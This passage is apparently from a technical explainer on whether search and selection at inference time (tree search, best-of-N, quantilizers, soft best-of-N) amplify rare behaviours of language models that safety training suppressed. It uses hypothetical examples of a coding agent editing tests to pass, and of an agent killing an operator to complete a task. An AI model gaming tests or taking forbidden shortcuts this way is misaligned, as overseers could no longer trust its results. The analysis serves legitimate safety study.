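Q(a) is the current estimate of the option's value, and P(a), the *prior*, is its probability under the proposer. The node has had n visits so far, n(a) of them to this option, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that is larger for options with a higher prior and shrinks as the search visits them.

Suppose c = 1 and there are two options. The ordinary one has a prior of 0.999 and a value of 0.5. The rare one has a prior of 0.001, and the scorer will wrongly give it a value of 1. Untried options start with an estimated value of 0.5. At first, every visit goes to the ordinary option. After n visits, its bonus has fallen to about 1/√n and the rare option's bonus has risen to 0.001 × √n, so the two are equal after about 1,000 visits. The search then tries the rare option, receives the scorer's value of 1, and gives that option every later visit.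 After about 2,000 total visits, the rare option has the majority, so a search that plays its most visited option will choose it.

PUCT differs from best-of-N, where a 1-in-1,000 output can become at most N times as likely. PUCT doesn't draw its options at random. It tries likely options before unlikely ones, so a small prior delays an option without limiting how often the search finally chooses it. A cap on visits therefore acts as a threshold. With 500 visits, the search in this example never tries the rare option, and with 5,000 it is certain to choose it. The threshold also depends on details that look unrelated to safety, such as the starting value of untried options. If that value is 0 instead of 0.5, the search first tries the rare option after about 250,000 visits.

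Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explained in general terms why the prior fades. They proved that the shares of visits under PUCT track the distribution y that maximises

(average value under y) − λ × KL(P‖y), with λ = c√n / (number of options + n).

The second term penalizes moving away from the prior. Its weight λ falls roughly as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many visits make the penalty about ten times weaker. If the search in the example had both values from the start, this formula would give the rare option about 80% of the visits at n = 100 and 98% at n = 10,000.

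Nobody designed this rate of decay as a safety measure. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, notes that PUCT's developers seem to have found the formula by experiment, and that its theoretical justification came later. Holding λ constant would help the prior keep its influence, but the search would then make less use of the information from extra visits.

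*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) was an early application to language models. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm then widely used to train models on human feedback, trains a second network to estimate how well an unfinished text will turn out. Developers usually discarded this network, but Liu and colleagues used it to score text in a tree search, with the trained model's probabilities as the prior. For each token, they ran simulated visits using PUCT, then chose a token according to its share of the visits.

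Two changes to the search affect rare outputs. The first limited each node to the k most probable tokens, so the search could never choose a token outside that list, whatever its value. The second gave untried tokens the estimated value of the text so far, because starting them at zero had made the search settle on the most probable token almost every time. This second change cut the delay from 250,000 visits to 1,000 in the example above.

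Compared with sampling from the same models, the search raised the success rate for steering a text's sentiment by 30 percentage points and reduced toxicity by 34%. Toxicity is much closer to safety-trained behaviour than accuracy is, so this is evidence that search can strengthen the effects of training. But the scorer and the proposer came from the same training, with the same goal. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the scorer gives high scores to outputs that training had suppressed.

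Newer systems still use the prior to guide the search without fixing its result. *PriorZero* (2026) supplies a language model's prior at the root of the tree for tasks such as the text adventure *Zork*. Early in training, the prior concentrated the search on sensible actions. Later, visits were more spread out than in a similar system without the prior. That is good for playing games, but it means the prior does not guarantee what the search will choose.

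### What if the scores for unfinished answers are wrong?

A *process verifier* scores unfinished answers. Ideally, it gives each partial answer the average final score of the completions the proposer would write from there. If a search weights each next token by the proposer's probability for it times the ideal score of the resulting partial answer, it samples exactly from the proposer's distribution reweighted by the final score. Learned verifiers only approximate the ideal score, and Rohatgi and colleagues studied how these approximation errors affect long answers.

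In one example, the proposer writes a, b or c with equal probability, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no c. With a perfect verifier, a and b would appear equally often. If the verifier overrates every partial answer ending in a by 10%, the chance of an a at each position rises from 50% to 52.4%, which is hardly noticeable in a short answer.

These small shifts add up over a long answer. Total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event under two distributions, grows in proportion to the verifier's error times the square root of the answer's length until it nears its maximum of 1. By a normal approximation, it is about 0.19 for 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. All of these answers are acceptable, so an accuracy test would not detect the shift, even though at 10,000 tokens the distribution of answers barely overlaps with the intended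 one.

In another example, the verifier's score arrives one token late, so it doesn't help in choosing the current token, and the search reproduces the proposer's own distribution. The late score does show whether the previous token was good, but a search that only moves forward can't use that information.

The VGB algorithm moves at random through the tree of partial answers. At each step it stays where it is with probability one half, and otherwise adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is its prior probability times the verifier's score for the resulting text, and the weight for deleting is the verifier's score for the current text. If the verifier overrates a partial answer, VGB enters it too often from the shorter text before it, but the weight for going back rises by the same factor. In the long run these errors cancel, and complete answers appear in proportion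 to their prior probability times their final score.

The main guarantee assumes that the final score is exact and that every intermediate score is within a constant factor of the ideal. The complete answers then come as close as desired to the target distribution after a number of moves that grows roughly as H², where H is the answer's length. A run may end on an unfinished answer, and repeating runs until one ends on a complete answer raises the total to about H³ moves, which a refinement can reduce to H². This is a lot of computation for long answers, but far less than sampling whole answers when that would take exponentially many attempts.

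The second guarantee is more realistic because it needs only average accuracy and no exact final score, but it is much weaker for safety. It ensures that VGB gives most of the target's typical answers at least a certain fraction of their intended probability. It sets no useful upper limit on the probability of anything else, including behaviour that training had made rare.

Even the main guarantee does not correct errors in the final score. If edited tests pass, VGB will return them in proportion to how often the proposer writes them, just as conditioning on a pass would.

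Most of the experiments measured how closely the outputs matched a target distribution, which bears more directly on trained dispositions than accuracy does. None of them tested safety-trained behaviour. On the a, b and c task with a learned verifier, VGB stayed closer to the target than forward-only sampling, and its advantage grew with length. In a second task, the small language model Qwen 2.5 0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB's error in the distribution of test lengths was 70, compared with 92 for forward-only sampling, but the two methods were about equal in the types and variety of tests. When the same model wrote sentences without the letter "e", a judging model rated VGB's sentences more coherent.

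Most of these gains required extra computation. But on a task of completing balanced bracket sequences, VGB's trade-off between accuracy and variety was competitive even with methods that queried the proposer about as often.

*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the approach from tokens to continuous outputs. Errors in the intermediate scores again change how the process divides its time among unfinished states, but they do not change the distribution of finished outputs. With J stages and bounded average error, the fraction of time the process spends at the finished stage is at least a constant times 1/J, so adding stages does not make finished outputs exponentially rare.

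### What does a capped search miss?

Capping the number of candidates makes search less likely to find rare good outputs as well as rare bad ones. If a correct solution appears once in 1,000 samples, best-of-100 misses it 90% of the time, however good the scorer is. Sriraman and Block proved that no selection rule can avoid this in general. If a better way of answering makes some outputs M times as likely as the proposer does, matching it can require roughly M samples, even with a perfect scorer.

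Choosing among candidates at every step can recover much of the performance lost to a small cap on their number. The arithmetic for the harmful 20-step plan also applies to a 20-step proof in which the proposer gets each step right half the time. Choosing the best of 100 whole proofs would succeed in about one run in 10,000, while choosing among four candidates per step with a reliable scorer would succeed in 27.5% of runs.

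Beam search loses some of this advantage because it can't return to a branch it has dropped. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed a case in which beam search does worse than sampling even when every score for an unfinished answer is exact. Those scores are averages over completions, and the branch with the best average may not contain the best answer.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that capping the search's width lowers accuracy only slightly if the search can still backtrack. The researchers set a target of up to 16 complete answers per problem for each method and averaged accuracy over four mathematics, logic and coding benchmarks. Qwen3-14B was both the proposer and the scorer. The token counts cover only the text it wrote as proposer.

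| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 38.8% | 36,400 |
| Beam search | 40.7% | 47,900 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 41.2% | 115,400 |
| Width-limited tree search | 45.7% | 29,700 |

Uncapped tree search used much of its computation on the first few steps, so it had to finish its answers with little guidance. The width-limited search spread its computation more evenly, and it used less partly because it stopped early once several answers agreed. In 59 of the 60 solved instances on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the search returned to an earlier step at least once, and in 10 it had already completed a wrong answer.

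A good scorer mattered more than the search method. On a different set of benchmarks, with Llama 3.1 8B as the proposer and a specialised reward model as the scorer, width-limited search reached 62.4%, compared with 39.6% for single samples. When Llama scored its own outputs, width-limited search fell to 45.1% and best-of-N fell to 40.2%, which is barely above the single-sample score.

The cap still has a drawback for long answers. Xu and colleagues note that weak partial answers can fill the places available at a given depth before the scorer has enough evidence against them. The search then has less room to go back and correct an early mistake.

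## What is gained by accepting any good-enough candidate?

Capping the number of candidates makes search safer by shortening it. A designer can also use a *satisficing* rule, which draws candidates one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. This rule gives no extra weight to the highest-scoring candidates, which tend to include the scorer's worst overestimates.

### From a threshold to a quantilizer

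Suppose a fraction q of the proposer's samples reach the threshold, and let M(y) be the proposer's probability of a passing output y. The rule returns y on the first draw with probability M(y). It needs a second draw with probability 1 − q, a third with probability (1 − q)², and so on, so the total probability of returning y is

M(y) × (1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …) = M(y)/q.

If each draw passes with probability q, every passing output becomes 1/q times as likely and every failing output becomes impossible, so the amplification factor is 1/q. The average number of draws is also 1/q. When q = 0.1, the average is ten draws, although about one search in 20 takes more than 28.

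A *quantilizer* instead fixes a fraction q and draws at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, so the threshold follows from q. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the rule in 2016. MIRI's announcement of that work, *New paper*, gives the example of a base distribution over the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. In a language-model search, the base distribution is the proposer. When a satisficer's threshold admits exactly a fraction q of the proposer's samples, the two rules are identical. If the cut-off falls in the middle of one likely output y, that output gets the remaining probability. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that this remainder is never more than M(y)/q, so the limit holds for every output.

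The two rules give different results when the task gets harder. One example is the coding agent from earlier, which edits the tests in 1 of 1,000 samples. Ties are again broken at random.

| Honest solutions | Edited tests, satisficer that waits for a pass | Average draws | Edited tests, quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 samples | 50% | 500 | 1.0% |
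| 30% of samples | 0.3% | 3.3 | 0.3% |

The satisficer has no fixed limit on how much more likely it can make an output, because its q is the pass rate, which falls as the task gets harder. On the impossible task, it keeps drawing until the agent cheats. It therefore needs a cap on draws and permission to return nothing. With a cap of N draws, it can make an output at most N or 1/q times as likely, whichever is smaller. The quantilizer picks from the top tenth of what the agent writes, which on the same task is nearly all honest failure. However, it also delivers the honest solution only 1% of the time in the middle row.

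Choosing at random among options that score well enough protects against a bad scorer only if few of those options are bad. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes the same point for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent explores every state, then settles in one picked at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ. If five of 100 such states are corrupt and have a true reward of zero, the agent can still expect a true reward of at least 0.95δ. An agent that went to the state with the highest observed reward might get nothing.

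### Where should the threshold go?

A single threshold for all prompts works badly. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, found that typical reward-model scores vary greatly from prompt to prompt, so a score that is exceptional for one question may be mediocre for another. They assign each draw a penalty c and stop when a candidate scores at least τ, the threshold at which the expected improvement over τ from one more draw equals c. Their algorithm estimates τ as it draws candidates. On two standard sets of chat prompts, it matched the reward of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer candidates on average. They did not test whether safety-trained behaviour survived.

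If a designer sets the threshold by the cost of a draw, the safety protection weakens every time computation gets cheaper. In one case Kalayci and colleagues work out, scores follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, and the rule accepts a fraction q = c/μ of samples, where c is the cost of a draw. When a draw costs 1% of the average reward, the rule accepts the top 1% of samples and can make an output up to 100 times as likely. Halving the cost doubles that limit.

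Still, stopping early helps. Any rule that decides when to stop from the candidates it has already seen can make an output at most T times as likely as it is under the proposer, where T is the rule's average number of draws on that prompt. (An output with probability M(y) turns up T × M(y) times on average in such a search, and the rule can't return it more often than it turns up.) Cutting the average number of draws on a prompt by a quarter lowers this limit by a quarter. But an adaptive rule cuts the most draws on easy prompts, and the prompts on which it keeps drawing may be the ones where the proposer is more likely to cheat.

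### How does a quantilizer compare with best-of-10?

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and best-of-10 have the same amplification factor, and both take about ten draws.

| | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest amplification | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score percentile | 95 | 91 |
| Chance of an answer outside the proposer's best tenth | 0% | 35% |
| KL divergence from the proposer | 2.3 nats | 1.4 nats |

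If the proposer's outputs are ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the quantilizer multiplies the probability of each output in the top tenth by 10 and sets the rest to 0. Its mean rank is 0.95, and its KL divergence from the proposer is log 10. Best-of-10 multiplies probabilities by close to 10 only near the top of the ranking, so its mean rank is lower, at 10/11 (about 0.91), and it diverges less from the proposer.

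The quantilizer gets better scores than best-of-10 here, but it isn't safer. Both rules make a rare behaviour about ten times as likely if the scorer ranks it above everything else. If 5% of outputs score higher than the behaviour, the quantilizer still makes it ten times as likely, but best-of-10 only 6.3 times.

Relaxing the quantilizer to q = 2/11 lowers its mean percentile to 91 as well, so the two rules can be compared at equal strength. Its limit is then 5.5 and its KL divergence is 1.7 nats. For the same average rank, it roughly halves the worst case but moves further from the proposer on average, so which rule looks better depends on the measure of distance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-N comes close to the best achievable trade-off between reward and KL divergence, which leaves a quantilizer little room to beat it by that standard.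 Even on the worst case, a factor of two is small when an estimate of p, the rate of bad behaviour in single samples, can be wrong by a factor of 20.

The quantilizer limits how likely any given output is to be returned, and that limit stays the same as the search grows. In practice, a designer can draw 100 candidates and pick at random from the ten with the highest scores. An output y appears 100 × M(y) times on average. Even if the scorer puts every copy in the top ten, each has a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the rule returns y with probability at most 10 × M(y). The same argument covers any search that draws 10m candidates and picks at random from the top m. With m = 1 this is best-of-10, and as m grows it approaches the exact quantilizer. The table gives the rate of edited tests on the task the agent never solves honestly.

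| Candidates | Picked at random from | Mean score percentile | Chance of an answer outside the best tenth | Edited tests | Edited tests under best-of-N with as many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | top 1 | 90.9 | 35% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | top 10 | 94.6 | 12% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | top 100 | 95.0 | 4% | 1.0% | 63% |

Accepting any good-enough candidate separates the safety setting from the computing budget. Under best-of-N, an engineer who doubles N to improve quality also doubles the amplification factor, perhaps without noticing. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (2026) studies models that control robots and reports that, as N grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores.

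However, going from 10 candidates to 100 takes ten times as much compute and improves the average answer by less than four percentile points. A designer who wants a limit of 10 and has to generate every candidate should probably use best-of-10. The quantilizer makes more sense when the candidates already exist, or when answers from the lower nine-tenths would be damaging.

The limit also lasts only as long as nobody changes q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows unnoticed, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Best-of-N has a similar setting in N, but raising N at least takes more computation. Someone who has already drawn 100 candidates can lower q from the top ten to the top one without any more computation.

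### Taylor's optimality theorem

Taylor proved that, under certain assumptions, no other rule with the same guarantee against overestimation achieves a higher average score than a quantilizer. An output's *overestimate* is the amount by which its score exceeds its true value. The proof assumes that overestimates are never negative and that the designer knows nothing else about them except that their average over the proposer's own samples is at most k. A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as the proposer does, so its average overestimate is at most k/q. MIRI gives the example of q = 0.1, where the quantilizer's average overestimate is at most ten times that of the original distribution.

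The quantilizer gets the highest average score of any rule that guarantees an average hidden harm of at most k/q. Suppose a rule makes some output y more than 1/q times as likely as it is under M. For all the designer knows, y has a hidden harm of k/M(y) and every other output has none, in which case the rule's average hidden harm exceeds k/q. So a rule with the guarantee can give each output y a probability of at most M(y)/q. Within that limit, a rule gets the highest average score by giving the best output its full allowance, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does.

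A designer needs to know k to choose the q that maximizes the guaranteed average true value. Suppose the score is the percentile rank, from 0 to 1, and k = 0.005. A single sample from the proposer then has a guaranteed average true value of 0.5 − 0.005, or about 0.50. For the quantilizer, the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k) = 0.1, where it equals 0.90. For best-of-10, it is 0.909 − 0.05, or 0.86. If k were 0.02, the best q would be 0.2, with a guarantee of 0.80.

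*Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* raises the question of why a rule meant to avoid extreme outputs should pick at random instead of taking the output at the 99th percentile. The first step of the proof also answers this question. Always returning the same output makes that output enormously more likely than it was before selection, and an adversarially chosen cost can take advantage of that concentration. Even drawing 100 candidates and returning the second best can make some outputs about 37 times as likely as they were before selection.

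Another suggestion there is to sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The limit rises only from 10 to about 11, and any exploit confined to the top 1% is excluded. According to one reply, this works when the disasters rank at the very top and the task needs nothing exceptional. It would remove every edited test on the coding task that the agent never solves honestly, but on the task it solves once in 1,000 samples, it would also remove every honest solution.

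### Which hidden costs does the guarantee cover?

Carey examined what happens when the theorem's assumptions change. Carey defines an output's true value as its score plus a hidden part, which averages at least −k over the base distribution. The best strategy depends on how far above or below zero the hidden part can be.

| What the designer knows about an output's true value | Strategy with the best guarantee |
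|---|---|
| It can fall far below the score, but exceed it by at most c | Quantilizer |
| It can exceed the score by any amount, but fall below it by at most c | Maximise the score or take an ordinary sample, whichever guarantees more |
| It can differ without limit in both directions | Take an ordinary sample |

Hidden benefits weaken the quantilizer's guarantee because the designer knows only an average over all outputs. With q = 0.1, the rule discards 90% of outputs. If each of those is better than it looks by c, they can offset an equal total loss in the 10% it keeps without changing that average, which lowers the guarantee by a further 9c.

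The first row seems about right for edited tests or false reports of success, because an output can be far worse than its score suggests and is rarely far better. It is less convincing for open-ended research, where an odd-looking answer might be a discovery.

Taylor's theorem requires only that the average hidden harm over the proposer's samples be at most k, so a single output can be arbitrarily harmful. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objected that the guarantee disappears unless every action's hidden harm has an upper bound, and the post's author doubted that useful bounds exist. The theorem doesn't need such a bound, and a known, modest limit on every output's harm would strengthen the case for simply maximising. But the objection mostly stands in practice, because the average is very hard to measure. An output that appears once in a million samples and does a million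 units of damage adds one unit to k, and a developer who tests 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. It is easier to apply the guarantee to the *rate* of a behaviour, where each occurrence counts as 1 and a developer can estimate the average by sampling.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, giving the agents a flawed score: rightward displacement in a car-driving task, forward lean for a hopping robot, and the ordinary game score in video pinball, where a known trick traps the ball between two bumpers. Each quantilizer learned to imitate the best-scoring fraction, q, of a set of human demonstrations. The agents trained to maximise the flawed score gamed it in all three tasks and did badly by the true measure, while the quantilizers did better. However, only the hopping quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, and in the other two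 tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

Pinball was the only task covered by Taylor's theorem, so the quantilizer should have done best on it. The likely reason it didn't is that there were only 380 pinball demonstrations, so the top 1% contained about four games. A language model wouldn't have this shortage, because it can produce as many samples as the designer will pay for. These were small control tasks with game scores, and they provide no evidence about safety training.

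### Do power and danger rise together?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing gains little when the base distribution is a language model, because lowering q raises the limit on breakthroughs and on catastrophes by the same factor. The model may also produce unlikely outputs by imitating a different kind of author. When asked for a brilliant biologist's plan, it might imitate that biologist on an exceptionally good day or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

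The argument is correct about the limits, but the starting rates matter just as much. Suppose 10% of samples solve a task and one in a million does something terrible. With an accurate scorer, a quantilizer at q = 0.1 makes a solution nearly certain and keeps the chance of the terrible output to at most 1 in 100,000. If only one sample in a million solves the task, no setting of q makes a solution likely without also allowing the terrible output to become common. One reply to the post roughly concedes this, recommending quantilizers where the base distribution is safe and the task doesn't require heavy filtering, but adds that the larger danger is a base distribution that was never safe. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A safety-trained proposer with measured rates of misbehaviour is a partial answer, since a designer can multiply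 those rates by 1/q and decide whether the result is tolerable.

The post also objects to the amount of computation required. Picking from the top fraction q supplies log₂(1/q) bits of selection and takes about 1/q samples. Ten samples give 3.3 bits and 100 give 6.6. Each further bit doubles the number of samples, so a larger model may be a better use of the computation. The same reply suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs so that users need only one sample, but the amplification is then part of the new model. If the filtering used q = 0.1 and the new model is also quantilized at q = 0.1, the combined limit on amplification is 100 relative to the original model.

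Counting bits also leads to the more dismissive argument that a quantilizer is just a maximiser with a very short output. If a fixed list of random samples from the base distribution is a few times 1/q entries long, at least one entry is almost certainly in the top fraction q, and identifying it takes only about log₂(1/q) bits. A perfect maximiser limited to that many bits of output would therefore do about as well as the quantilizer. Alignment researchers had already found restricted output channels unsatisfactory, so by this argument quantilizers fail too.

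The equivalence is sound, but the conclusion depends on what the samples are. If they are random motor commands for a robot, almost none do anything useful, so useful behaviour requires an extremely small q. If they are attempts by people steering the robot to make coffee, and half succeed, two bits are enough to do better than the people. A language-model search is protected by the small number of bits, because the scorer contributes only 3.3 and the proposer's training determines everything else. The equivalence also applies only to the output. A real maximiser behind a narrow channel might look for other ways to affect the world, but a program that sorts 100 scores does not.

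### Long tasks

Several bits of selection at each step soon add up. People replying to the question about cutting off the upper end pointed out that 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, do not make a 99th-percentile policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each of 100 steps can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it would be without selection, so the useful limit applies only if the rule ranks complete sequences. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

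Ranking complete sequences is not enough if the designer insists on success. *The murderous shortcut* gives a toy example in which an agent must place N bricks in a row, one per step, beside a clumsy human operator. At each step the proposer places a sound brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly one with probability 1/4, and otherwise almost always does nothing. Safety training has reduced the chance that it kills the operator and places a brick in the same move to 10⁻²⁰ per step. The operator knocks over any tower that contains a wobbly brick, but wobbly bricks are fine once the operator is dead.

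To finish the tower without a killing, a run must place a sound brick at every step, with probability 1/4 each time. After a killing, either kind of brick will do, so the probability rises to 1/2 per step. Among runs that finish the tower, each additional brick therefore doubles the odds of a killing. The probability of a killing in these runs passes 50% at 65 bricks and exceeds 99% by 75. For 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to reduce the rate of killing to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If wobbly bricks were harmless from the start, killing would add no new ways to succeed, and the agent would remain safe until N was around 10²⁰.

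This is a more extreme version of the impossible coding task. The danger comes from fixing the threshold at "tower finished" and accepting whatever q that implies, which for 75 bricks is roughly 10⁻⁴². A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would be at most ten times as likely as the proposer to kill someone, and it would essentially never build the tower. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible wherever one forbidden action, such as obtaining an administrator's password, makes many later plans workable.

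An older objection to satisficing is that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, since a maximiser would certainly clear the threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will usually avoid this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. That reply is getting weaker for coding agents, because writing a program that searches for the highest score is ordinary work for them. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to preserve the quantilizing rule when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

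### Holding harmlessness above a threshold

Designers can also apply a threshold to one quality while maximising another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces a method called SITAlign, which does this while the model writes. At each token, a model already tuned for one reward, such as helpfulness, proposes its ten likeliest next tokens. SITAlign estimates how each would turn out by sampling completions and scoring them with two reward models. It then weights each token by

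(its probability under the tuned model) × exp((helpfulness + λ × harmlessness)/β),

where β sets how strongly the scores count and λ is the price of harmlessness. The price is zero when the text is already on course to meet the harmlessness threshold, and rises when it isn't. Solving for λ exactly would be too slow, so the method uses an approximation.

To set the threshold, the researchers had Zephyr-7B-β, a small open model, write 20 responses to each test prompt from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model scored the responses' harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether samples from each score range were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the samples above −12 to be harmless, so the researchers made −12 the threshold. Up to one in ten responses that pass could still be harmful.

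SITAlign was compared with MOD, a method that maximises a weighted mixture of the rewards, in three settings.

| Dataset | Model | Maximised | Held above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

GPT-4 compared each method's responses with a baseline model's, and the *win-tie rate* is the share of comparisons that a method won or tied. SITAlign beat MOD on the quality being maximised in all three settings, by 22.3% in the first and about 10% in the second. MOD had the higher win-tie rate on the qualities that only had to meet a threshold, including harmlessness. Raising the harmlessness threshold improved harmlessness slightly, up to a plateau, and reduced helpfulness.

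SITAlign gave up some harmlessness to gain helpfulness, and the level of harmlessness it accepted was not demanding. The researchers set the threshold to give a 50% win-tie rate on harmlessness. Ties count in a method's favour, so a method at 50% loses at least as often as it wins. The threshold also applies to an average over possible continuations, so very harmless continuations can compensate for a few harmful ones. This is much weaker than rejecting every response below −12, and it places no useful limit on how much more likely a rare output can become. The paper's bound on KL divergence grows with the length of the response. The method also takes a lot of computation, since ten candidate tokens at each step mean at least 2,000 sampled completions for a 200-token answer.

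The experiment used judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, which are closer to trained dispositions than accuracy is. But it did not track whether requests the original model refused were still refused, and the paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces reward hacking.

A designer can also build a threshold into the reward. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked which reward between 0 and B a designer should give a system that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. They proved that the best reward is B for every response whose true reward is above a threshold and 0 for every response below it. The best threshold equals the average true reward that the resulting system achieves.

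With a penalty weight of β, the odds of any response above the threshold relative to any response below it are multiplied by e^(B/β). The result is a quantilizer with a soft cutoff, because responses below the threshold become rarer but are still possible. In their illustration, a model gives a neutral answer to a political question 10% of the time. With B/β = 3, the shaped reward raises that to 69%, while discarding every other answer would raise it to 100%.

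This optimality result concerns reward and assumes that the scorer is correct, an assumption Taylor's theorem avoids. Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the threshold with two 8-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 rated the resulting responses as good as or better than those from the unshaped reward about 67% of the time. They did not measure whether safety-trained behaviour survived.

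## Is a weighted random choice safer than taking the top score?

Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, so if the scorer badly overrates one candidate, that candidate wins, however good the others are. A quantilizer reduces this risk by choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction, ignoring score differences within it. *Soft best-of-N* also chooses at random, but gives higher-scoring candidates a better chance.

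### How soft best-of-N chooses

The rule draws N candidates, scores them, and returns candidate i, whose score is rᵢ, with probability

e^(λrᵢ) / (e^(λr₁) + … + e^(λr_N)).

The designer sets λ. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance of being chosen, so the rule amounts to ordinary sampling from the proposer. As λ grows, the rule approaches best-of-N.

Suppose the coding agent from earlier writes three candidates, and the score is the share of tests passed. Two are honest attempts that pass 60% and 80% of the tests. The third edits the tests and passes them all.

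| λ | Honest, score 0.6 | Honest, score 0.8 | Edited tests, score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| 5 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 98% |

The odds between two candidates depend only on λ times the difference in their scores. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so a λ that suits one reward model may be useless with another. The random choice also helps least when the scorer's error is largest. If the edited tests scored 3 instead of 1, the rule would choose them almost every time at λ = 5. Replacing the scores with percentile ranks avoids this problem.

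*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-N to approximate the distribution proportional to M(y)e^(λr(y)), which offers the best trade-off between average score and KL divergence from the proposer. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, because that would mean scoring every possible text. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the paper proves that soft best-of-N comes within sinh²(λ/2)/N nats of it. This bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.014 nats with 100 candidates at λ = 2, but the same guarantee takes about 400,000 candidates at λ = 10.

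Softening can also limit amplification. If all scores lie within a range R, no candidate's chance of being chosen exceeds 1/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−λR)), so the rule can make an output at most

N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−λR))

times as likely as under the proposer. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use the logarithm of this expression as a bound on KL divergence. With λ = 2 and scores between 0 and 1, the limit is 6.9 at N = 100 and never exceeds e², about 7.4, however many candidates the search draws.

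This is an advantage over best-of-N, but the soft rule gets it by selecting less strongly. If the scores are percentile ranks and the pool is very large, the soft rule needs λ = 11 to match the average rank of best-of-10. It can then make an output up to 11 times as likely as it was before selection, compared with 10 times for best-of-10 and 5.5 times for a quantilizer with the same average rank. Of the three, the soft rule has the lowest KL divergence but the highest worst-case amplification.

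### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. This is called the winner's curse. If all candidates are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution, the top score among ten candidates is too high by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the top score among 1,000 by 3.2.

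Whether overestimation lowers the true reward depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?*. If the errors are normally distributed and equally spread for good and bad answers, drawing more candidates never lowers the true reward. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, the winner's true reward eventually falls back to that of a single sample. If the errors vary most on the worst answers, the winner can end up worse than a single sample.

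Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem is that as selection strengthens, for example as N grows in best-of-N, the average true reward changes direction at most once. It can therefore keep rising, rise and then fall (reward hacking), fall and then rise, or only fall. The proof uses the fact that raising N slightly shifts probability from outputs below some percentile to those above it.

They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Gui and colleagues proved that, as N grows, the expected true reward of best-of-N has no more turning points than the curve of true reward against score percentile, so a single peak is guaranteed only if that curve has one. Suppose the good answers are those scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and all others are bad. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5%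 at N = 50 and 63% at N = 1,000. A designer who stopped increasing N at the first decline would choose N = 3 and never learn that N = 5,000 gives a good answer 99% of the time.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues proposed *best-of-Poisson* as an alternative with only one, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more candidate than that number, and returns the highest-scoring one. When the scores are percentile ranks, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the lowest possible for the same average rank.

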